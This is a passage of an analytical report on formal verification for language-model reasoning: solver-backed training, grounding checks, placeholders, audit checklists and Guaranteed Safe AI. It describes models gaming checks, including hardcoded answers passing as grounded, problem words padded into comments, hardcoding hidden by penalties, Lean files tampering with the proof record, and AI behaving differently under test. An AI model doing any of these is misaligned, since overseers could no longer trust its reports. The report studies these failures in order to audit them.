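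2. **Sorting.** A script labels each run. A *Gold* run ends properly with the right answer, and its Z3 code is executable, non-trivial and grounded in the problem. A *Silver* run has the right answer but weak formal support. A *Rejected* run is wrong, unfinished or malformed, or contains no solver call.
3. **Supervised training.** A smaller model learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and tool calls from the Gold runs. It reads Z3's output as context but doesn't learn to predict it.
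4. **Preference training.** The model learns from pairs of runs on the same problem, one Gold and one Silver or Rejected.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also used preference training, against Tool-Induced Myopia. In *Sequent-Prover*, the method is direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β[*r*(Gold) − *r*(other)])

Here *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of a run's current probability to its probability at the end of supervised training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the Gold run becomes more probable relative to the other one.

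Of the 14,307 runs, 10,785 were Gold, 464 were Silver and 2,995 were Rejected (the other 63 failed for technical reasons). Silver runs were only about 13% of the possible negative examples, so the preference training probably taught the model mainly to avoid wrong and unfinished runs, and only slightly to avoid right answers with decorative calls.

### How the grounding and triviality checks work

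The grounding check compares words. It lists the words in the problem, discards about 50 common ones such as "the" and some generic ones such as "question", and counts how many of the rest appear anywhere in the code:

grounding = problem words found in the code / all remaining problem words

A score of at least 0.25 passes. Below that, *Sequent-Prover* calls the code "decorative".

Code is *trivial* if it meets any of these conditions:

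- It is empty.
- It declares no constants or functions and has fewer than two assertions.
- All its assertions are literal truths or contradictions, such as 1 = 1.
- It has fewer than 40 characters, not counting spaces, and at most one assertion.

These checks would catch a program that only prints a message, but not a hardcoded seating. This is the short program with three fixed chairs from the start of the report, in SMT-LIB, the text format that Z3 reads:

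```lisp
(declare-const ann Int)
(declare-const bob Int)
(declare-const cy Int)
(assert (= ann 1))
(assert (= bob 2))
(assert (= cy 3))
(check-sat)
```

The seating problem has about eight words that count toward the score: Ann, Bob, Cy, sit, chairs, chair, somewhere and left. The three names appear in the code, so it scores 3/8, or 0.375, and passes. The code isn't trivial under any of the four conditions, and Z3 returns sat. If the run ended properly with this seating as its answer, it would count as Gold, although the code contains neither of the seating rules. A faithful program that calls the people `x`, `y` and `z` would score 0 unless its comments used any of these words.

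A model could also raise its score by putting the problem's words into comments. To test for this, the developers removed all comments and measured grounding again. The trained 4-billion-parameter model still scored 0.081 higher than the untrained one.

The developers use the same checks to evaluate the finished models. They call an attempt *verified-correct* if the answer is right and its Z3 calls include at least one that returned a verdict, one that was grounded and one that was non-trivial. Different calls can meet these three conditions, and `unknown` counts as a verdict. In such an attempt, the model made some serious use of Z3, but its final answer may not follow from the results.

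### What the training changed

The main evaluation covers 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. These are the results for the 4B model:

| Measure | Untrained | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the right answer | 85.6% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Problems with all four attempts right | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| Z3 calls per attempt | 4.10 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
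| Calls that ended in an error | 41.3% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Calls that returned unsat | 12.3% | 35.0% | 35.3% |

Most of the gain came from supervised training. Part of that gain is better code, since the untrained model's calls failed about twice as often. On one problem, the untrained model wrote invalid SMT-LIB, switched between logics, including one that doesn't exist, and used up its ten rounds without giving an answer. The trained model made two ordering mistakes on the same problem and fixed them after Z3 returned an error message.

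The rise in unsat results suggests a more useful change, because only unsat can prove or refute a claim. On a FOLIO problem about renting an apartment, the untrained model tested only the negation of the claim, got sat and answered Uncertain. The trained model also tested the claim itself, got unsat and correctly answered False.

Larger models had less room to improve. The untrained 27B model already got all four attempts right on 97.7% of the problems. Supervised training lowered this to 97.1%, and preference training then raised it to 98.6%.

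### What the ablations measure

The developers also trained variants of the 4B model and tested them on 1,000 problems from five benchmarks that were not used for training:

| Training | Attempts right | All four attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on Gold runs | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| Supervised, then preference training | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Supervised, then more supervised training | 59.1% | 44.0% |
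| Supervised, on final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| Supervised, without the grounding and triviality checks | 58.3% | 40.3% |

Training on final answers alone did far worse, so the right answers themselves can't explain the gains. But this variant left out both the teacher's reasoning and its Z3 calls, so the drop doesn't show how much the solver contributed.

Removing the grounding and triviality checks lowered the all-four rate by only 0.6 points, or about six problems. One reason is that the checks excluded few examples. There were 464 Silver runs and 10,785 Gold ones, so the two training sets probably differed by about 4% at most. The comparison also covers only accuracy and consistency, so it doesn't show whether the model trained without the checks wrote more decorative programs.

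Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their share of verified-correct attempts. The trained 9B model was 1.0 point less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, but its share of verified-correct attempts was 34.9 points higher. The trained 27B model was 2.7 points more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, and its share was 34.1 points higher. Some of the gap in verified-correct attempts may be stylistic, because the developers selected their training runs with the same word-matching check, and GPT-OSS-120B may use shorter names.

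The scores in the two tables are not comparable. The preference-trained 4B model was right in 60.3% of attempts in the ablations, but in the main evaluation it was right in 89.5% of attempts on the three spatial reasoning benchmarks that also appear in the ablations. The reason for this gap is unclear, so the ablation scores are useful mainly for comparing the variants with each other.

### When the model supplies the premises

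Only about 15% of the problems in the main evaluation come from the group the developers call hard reasoning. A third are multiple-choice questions, many about common sense or general knowledge, and another 11% are free-form questions from sets such as TriviaQA. Many of the questions in both groups don't contain the facts needed to answer them.

One of the benchmarks, StrategyQA, became known for the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To answer it with Z3, a model has to supply the date of Aristotle's death, the date of the first laptop and the rule that people can't use things invented after they die. Z3 then compares two numbers, and it does even less for a question about a single fact. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it can state this as a premise, add its negation and get unsat, which confirms only that the premise implies itself. The program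 also passes the grounding check if it uses the words of the question.

A solver can still help with such questions if the answer requires arithmetic or a long chain of deductions from the supplied facts. It can also reveal assumptions that contradict each other. In one FOLIO problem, an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The right answer is Uncertain, because no premise rules out an animal being both a rabbit and a turtle. The untrained 4B model added a premise ruling that out and answered False. The trained model added one too, but the solver then returned unsat for both the claim and its negation. The model concluded that its additions had made the premises contradictory, removed them and answered Uncertain.

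In FOLIO, conclusions must follow from the stated premises alone. In a test of common sense, though, it would be reasonable and perhaps necessary to assume that a rabbit isn't a turtle. The checks on the code can't distinguish between the two cases.

The scores don't show how much Z3 helps with general knowledge, because every model in these comparisons had access to it. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 95.6% to 99.2% on free-form questions and from 63.0% to 93.1% on hard reasoning, but some of the improvement probably came from fewer errors and unfinished runs. The untrained 27B model scored 100.0% on the 800 free-form questions, so they were either easy for it or graded leniently. Running the same questions without the solver would be a better test.

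### Warnings and batches

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways to stop formalizers from solving the problem in the reasoning trace and compared each with the original prompt on the same problems.

They wrote two warnings, each with an example about calculating someone's wages. The first warns against working out the answer and then writing code that prints it. The second warns against putting the problem's numbers into calculations before writing any code. Both include a good response that names the quantities and describes the steps without doing the arithmetic.

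The warnings lowered the average solver-like share of a trace from 20% to between 14% and 15%. Most traces still contained some solving, and overall accuracy didn't change. Hardcoding fell much more. GPT-OSS had hardcoded 40 of its 100 Python programs for Meeting Planning, and with the warnings it hardcoded none or one. The number of partly fixed programs went from 11 to 15 with one warning and to 7 with the other. These programs calculate the times but visit the friends in an order that the model chose in its trace, so penalizing the visible signs of a behavior can make it harder to see without removing it.

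*Batching* puts several problems of the same kind into one prompt and asks for a separate program for each. The model can design the encoding once, but if it solves in prose, it has to work through each problem separately. With five problems per prompt, solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62%. Other reasoning fell about as much, so the solver-like share hardly changed. Accuracy dropped by 5.9 points on average and by 15 to 26 points on ZebraLogic. Batching worked better for GPT-OSS's Python programs on the two scheduling datasets, where even with ten problems per prompt, solver-like tokens fell by 91% and accuracy was 3 points higher than with single problems.

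### Hiding the values until the program runs

The most effective change was to hide the values that the model would need to solve the problem itself. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, days, times, durations and places with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`. They shuffled the numbering, so `T1` may be later than `T2`. The program receives a table with the real values only when it runs.

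In the seating puzzle, the prompt could say that there are `N1` chairs, that Person1 sits somewhere to the left of Person2, and that Person3 is not in chair `C1`. The model would write everything below except the line with the values:

```python
from z3 import *

VALUES = {"N1": 3, "C1": 1}        # added when the program runs

p1, p2, p3 = Ints("p1 p2 p3")
s = Solver()
for chair in (p1, p2, p3):
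    s.add(chair >= 1, chair <= VALUES["N1"])
s.add(Distinct(p1, p2, p3))
s.add(p1 < p2)                     # Person1 is left of Person2
s.add(p3 != VALUES["C1"])          # Person3 is not in chair C1
print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

Even a model that guesses there are three chairs can't safely hardcode a seating. Ann-Bob-Cy is valid if `C1` is 1 or 2 but not 3, and each of the other two orders with Ann to the left of Bob also fails for one value. Similarly, a model can't find a free half hour in a calendar if it doesn't know which meetings come first, but it can still write code that compares the times.

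Placeholders reduced solver-like tokens by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. On the same problems, the warnings reduced them by 32% and 18%. The true effect of placeholders may be slightly larger, because the LLM judge sometimes mistook reasoning about the code for solving. A person checked ten paragraphs that the judge had labelled solver-like and found that only four were.

Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval -0.5 to +5.9). The largest gain was for GPT-OSS's Python programs for Meeting Planning, from 66% to 82%. Of the 28 problems it newly got right, 13 had previously had a program that took something from the trace. The models therefore didn't need to solve the problems in prose to write good programs for these tasks, although they were sometimes less efficient when they didn't. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, while GPT-OSS's became 31%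 shorter. In the longest traces the researchers read, Qwen was preparing for values it couldn't see, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00.

Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders only on two scheduling datasets and two models, because the method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. If a logic grid puzzle replaces "red" with `Color1` and "dog" with `Pet1`, the model can still work out from the clues which color goes with which pet. A theorem to prove in Lean or a claim about a contract usually has no values to hide.

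Someone also has to replace the values before the model reads the question. That is easy when problems follow a template or come from a database, such as a company's calendar system. For a question in a user's own words, another model would probably have to replace them, and that model could miss a value or treat two different times as the same one.

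## What a formal record lets an auditor establish

Placeholders can prevent a hardcoded answer, but an auditor usually sees a case only after the work is done. By then the auditor has only a record of the question, a program or Lean file, the tool's output, the answer and perhaps a reasoning trace. The auditor has to decide from this record whether the formal work supports the answer.

### Finding an answer and justifying it

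A model can find an answer one way and justify it another. Mathematicians often guess a result years before anyone proves it, and the guess doesn't weaken the proof. Likewise, a redundant call to Z3 can fully justify a seating that the model found in prose, as long as the question is whether the seating is allowed, not whether it is the only one.

*Theoria* (2026) describes a system in which one component proposes an answer in ordinary language and another rewrites it as a starting state followed by explicit steps. The second component must introduce each premise in its own step before using it, and can reject the answer if it finds a false fact or an unjustified leap. Specialized judges then audit the steps. The design does not depend on either component being reliable, so the first can propose creative answers freely. The steps are still informal, so passing the judges is weaker evidence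 than a proof that Lean accepts.

An auditor who only wants to know whether an answer is right can often skip the trace. The trace matters for predicting how the model will do on harder problems, because a model that solves easy problems in prose, as GPT-OSS often did, may not be able to program a search for the harder ones.

### What the auditor has to confirm

| To confirm | Evidence |
|---|---|
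| Each premise comes from the question or is an openly stated assumption | A quotation from the source next to each formal statement |
| The formal version is faithful and not vacuous | A review of each statement, concrete test cases, and a run on the premises alone |
| The tool really ran on this file | A log from the software that ran it, with the exact input, the tool's version and the raw output |
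| The verdict is correct for this file | A certificate that a separate program has checked |
| The answer follows from the verdict | A fixed rule that computes the answer |

Xu and colleagues give one of their judges a strict version of the first check. For each formal statement, the judge must copy the exact source words that it expresses, and a statement without a quotation fails. A general rule that no source sentence states also fails, "however true it is in the world". This suits a puzzle, but a question about Aristotle and laptops needs outside facts, and the auditor should then ask for a source for each one. A quotation also shows only where a statement came from, so the reversed rule `bob < ann` could appear next to the correct source sentence about Ann and Bob.

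The log has to include failed runs. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke compared solver pipelines with chain of thought, and their software picked an answer option at random whenever a model wrote an invalid formula. They disclose this, and it is a reasonable way to score a benchmark, but someone who saw only the answers would credit some lucky guesses to the solver.

If the record contains no certificate, the auditor can run the same file through a second solver. This is weaker than checking a proof, but it would probably expose a bug in the first solver. Neither check covers the sentence the user reads, so Huang and Deng compute the answer from the verdict.

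In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. In the earlier example, Ann sits left of Bob, his neighbors can hear him, and the model wants to prove that Ann can hear him. Suppose it adds the premise that she sits next to him:

```lean
axiom h2 : NextTo ann bob                    -- invented
theorem goal : Hears ann bob := p2 ann h2
#print axioms goal
-- the list contains Person, ann, bob, NextTo, Hears, p2 and h2
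```

The list contains `h2`, which has no source in the text, and omits `p1`, so the proof never used the fact that Ann sits left of Bob. An unused premise can be harmless, since many puzzles include irrelevant facts, but here it is a second reason to look closer. The list would not reveal a mistranslated premise, and the comparison of stages by Kim and colleagues also missed such premises. For a theorem in ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms. The entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.

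The auditor should also recheck the proof outside the original session. A Lean file can run code while Lean processes it, and that code can tamper with the record of what Lean has accepted. The program lean4checker rechecks the compiled proof with Lean's kernel, its core proof checker. An independently written checker, such as Nanoda, also protects against a bug in the kernel itself.

### Two records of the seating puzzle

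Suppose two records both correctly answer yes when asked whether Ann must sit in chair 1. The following code runs each record's premises in Z3. It labels every constraint so that, after an unsat result, Z3 can list a set of labelled constraints that contradict each other, called an *unsat core*.

```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")

sound = {
    "chairs 1 to 3": And([And(c >= 1, c <= 3) for c in (ann, bob, cy)]),
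    "one person per chair": Distinct(ann, bob, cy),
    "Ann is left of Bob": ann < bob,
    "Cy is not in chair 1": cy != 1,
}
decorative = {
    "Ann is in chair 1": ann == 1,
    "Bob is in chair 2": bob == 2,
    "Cy is in chair 3": cy == 3,
}

def audit(premises):
    s = Solver()
    for label, rule in premises.items():
        s.assert_and_track(rule, label)
    print(s.check())                     # premises alone: sat for both
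    s.assert_and_track(ann != 1, "negated claim")
    print(s.check(), s.unsat_core())     # unsat for both

audit(sound)        # core: all four rules and the negated claim
audit(decorative)   # core: "Ann is in chair 1" and the negated claim
```

| Check | Sound record | Decorative record |
|---|---|---|
| Premises come from the question | Yes, all four | No, none of the three |
| Faithful and not vacuous | Faithful, and the premises are consistent | Consistent, but both seating rules are missing |
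| Logged run | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate | None of the six orders obeys the rules with Ann elsewhere | `ann == 1` contradicts `ann != 1` |
| Answer follows from verdict | Yes | Yes |

The decorative record has a real run and a valid certificate, and it passes the two-run test. It fails only the check that requires someone to compare the formulas with the question. The same premises would also "prove" that Bob must sit in chair 2, which is false.

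In a 300-line program, the unsat core shows the auditor where to start. Here it reduces the decorative proof to a single premise that restates the claim. But it can't reveal a rule that the model left out, so the auditor still has to go through the question sentence by sentence.

### How far the case for auditability holds

Supporters of formal tools argue that formal records are easier to audit than prose because the auditor has to trust only a small checker, any remaining errors are in a specification that people can read, and anyone can repeat the run.

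The first reason applies well to Lean and to certificates that a small program can check. It applies less well to a bare verdict from Z3, which is a large and complicated program. Repeatability is an advantage over asking a model the same question again. Rerunning the solver may produce a different valid seating, or `unknown` if the time limit is too short, but `sat` should never turn into `unsat`.

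There is also some evidence that errors end up in the specification. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that once a model reliably wrote valid formulas, its remaining errors were mainly mismatches in meaning. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) studies models that write code along with a proof that it meets a given specification. The researchers read five random successes for each language and data source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So roughly a quarter of these proofs were about a different task from the intended one. The researchers found these faults by reading, but they were specialists who knew what to look for.

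### Can people spot a wrong specification?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. None of the papers had tested this on people. The researchers then tested it with 62 participants, some of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of constraints on a robot's movements, written in signal temporal logic, which describes what must hold at which times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan met the constraints.

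Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were especially likely to approve constraints that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan, which is the same mistake as concluding from one seating that Bob *must* sit in chair 2.

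Translating the symbols into English didn't measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. But their confidence was high and about the same whether they were right or wrong.

In a follow-up with 55 people, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) required some groups to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. Accuracy was 66% to 67% in these groups and 62% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%.

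The studies probably overstate how hard it is to audit a short puzzle, because checking that `ann < bob` matches a sentence is easier than predicting everything a robot might do under a set of constraints. They are more relevant to long specifications, where the rules interact and an auditor has to notice what they allow together.

Agreement between several translations may also reassure a reviewer, but a model often repeats the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* gives the example of a function that should return the largest index where a list goes down, or −1 if it never does. Only five of 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash were correct. Eight shared an error that allowed −1 for every list, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version.

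To address this, the researchers have the model write the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that it can't simply reuse the same structure in both. The system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming problems and 42.9% on another. The method should help less when the model misinterprets the question, since both versions can contain the same error.

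### Showing people cases and assumptions

People do better when they can judge concrete cases. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that starts with several candidate formulas, finds cases on which they disagree, and asks the user to accept or reject each case. A candidate normally drops out after two answers that contradict it. For the seating puzzle, PICK could show the order Ann, Cy, Bob, which "left of" allows and "immediately left of" forbids, and the user could judge it without reading either formula.

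The researchers tested this with 50 people in each group. On four tasks with regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, 22% to 62% of participants chose correctly from the list of candidates alone, and 58% to 84% did with PICK. On three access-control policies, 40% to 46% chose correctly without PICK and 60% to 70% with it. Some of the individual differences were too small to rule out chance.

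One task, about calendar dates, had no correct candidate. Only 26% of the people who read the list noticed this, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged cases. Experience helped little. None of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions got both this task and the hardest other one right. About a third of the policy answers were still wrong with PICK, which needs a formal language in which software can compute where two candidates differ.

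Another option is to show the reviewer a back-translation of the formula into English. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) has one model write the back-translation without seeing the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat it, and a second model compares the two texts. The comparison can help a person decide where to look, but Siu's results are a reason not to assume that English makes a specification easy to judge. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found models useful for flagging suspect specifications but not reliable enough to make the final decision.

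For contracts, Wang and colleagues would show lawyers only the smallest set of assumptions that would change a Neutral verdict. In the confidentiality example, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose for which the information was disclosed. This is a good use of a lawyer's time, because deciding whether to accept that assumption takes legal rather than logical judgment.

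Wang and colleagues present this as future work and haven't tested it. A solver can choose among assumptions, but someone has to write them first, and a model that does so may leave out the important one. The method also doesn't address unfounded axioms already in the formalization. If these produce a definite verdict, the lawyer never gets a question. Wang and colleagues also warn that users may treat formal output as infallible.

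### A commercial check

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as a parental leave policy. A language model turns it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect and test. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables, and a solver checks it against the rules.

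The solver's guarantee covers only this last comparison. A result of "valid" means that the translated answer follows from the formal rules and the translated facts. That answer can still be wrong if the rules misstate the document, the document is out of date, or the employee gave a wrong date. Amazon's advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" is a measured success rate for a process that includes translation, not a mathematical guarantee.

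### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, applies the idea of a checkable record to the behavior of whole AI systems. The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including uncertainties. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

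Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone aren't enough when someone is trying to break a system's safety measures, because an attacker may find dangerous inputs that the testers missed. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. A proof about every input the formal model covers would avoid both problems.

The paper ranks approaches to specification on a scale from 0 to 7 and acknowledges that specifications get harder to write as the setting becomes more open-ended. In one of its more ambitious examples, a machine that makes DNA would need a proof that the risk of harmful uses of a requested sequence stays below a cautious limit. The world model and the specification are the formalization in the audit list, and the certificate does not show that they are right. If the world model omits one way a sequence can cause harm, the proof can be valid even though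 the sequence is dangerous.

Critics think such a world model is far out of reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the DNA proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who wrote verified software instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Other critics point to how engineers use formal verification today. Engineers verified part of the design of the Perseverance rover's landing computer. That ruled out certain design faults but guaranteed nothing about the landing, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere.

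Supporters accept many of these difficulties, but they expect more powerful adversaries to make strong guarantees more necessary and AI with better mathematical abilities to make them easier to produce. Recent progress in automated proof suggests they are right about the second point for the verifier. It helps much less with the specification, because a better prover doesn't determine what counts as harm, and even experts make mistakes when they formalize published theorems. The proposal therefore looks most realistic where engineers can already define failure precisely, such as a program reading memory it shouldn't, and least realistic for risks that depend on biology or human behavior.
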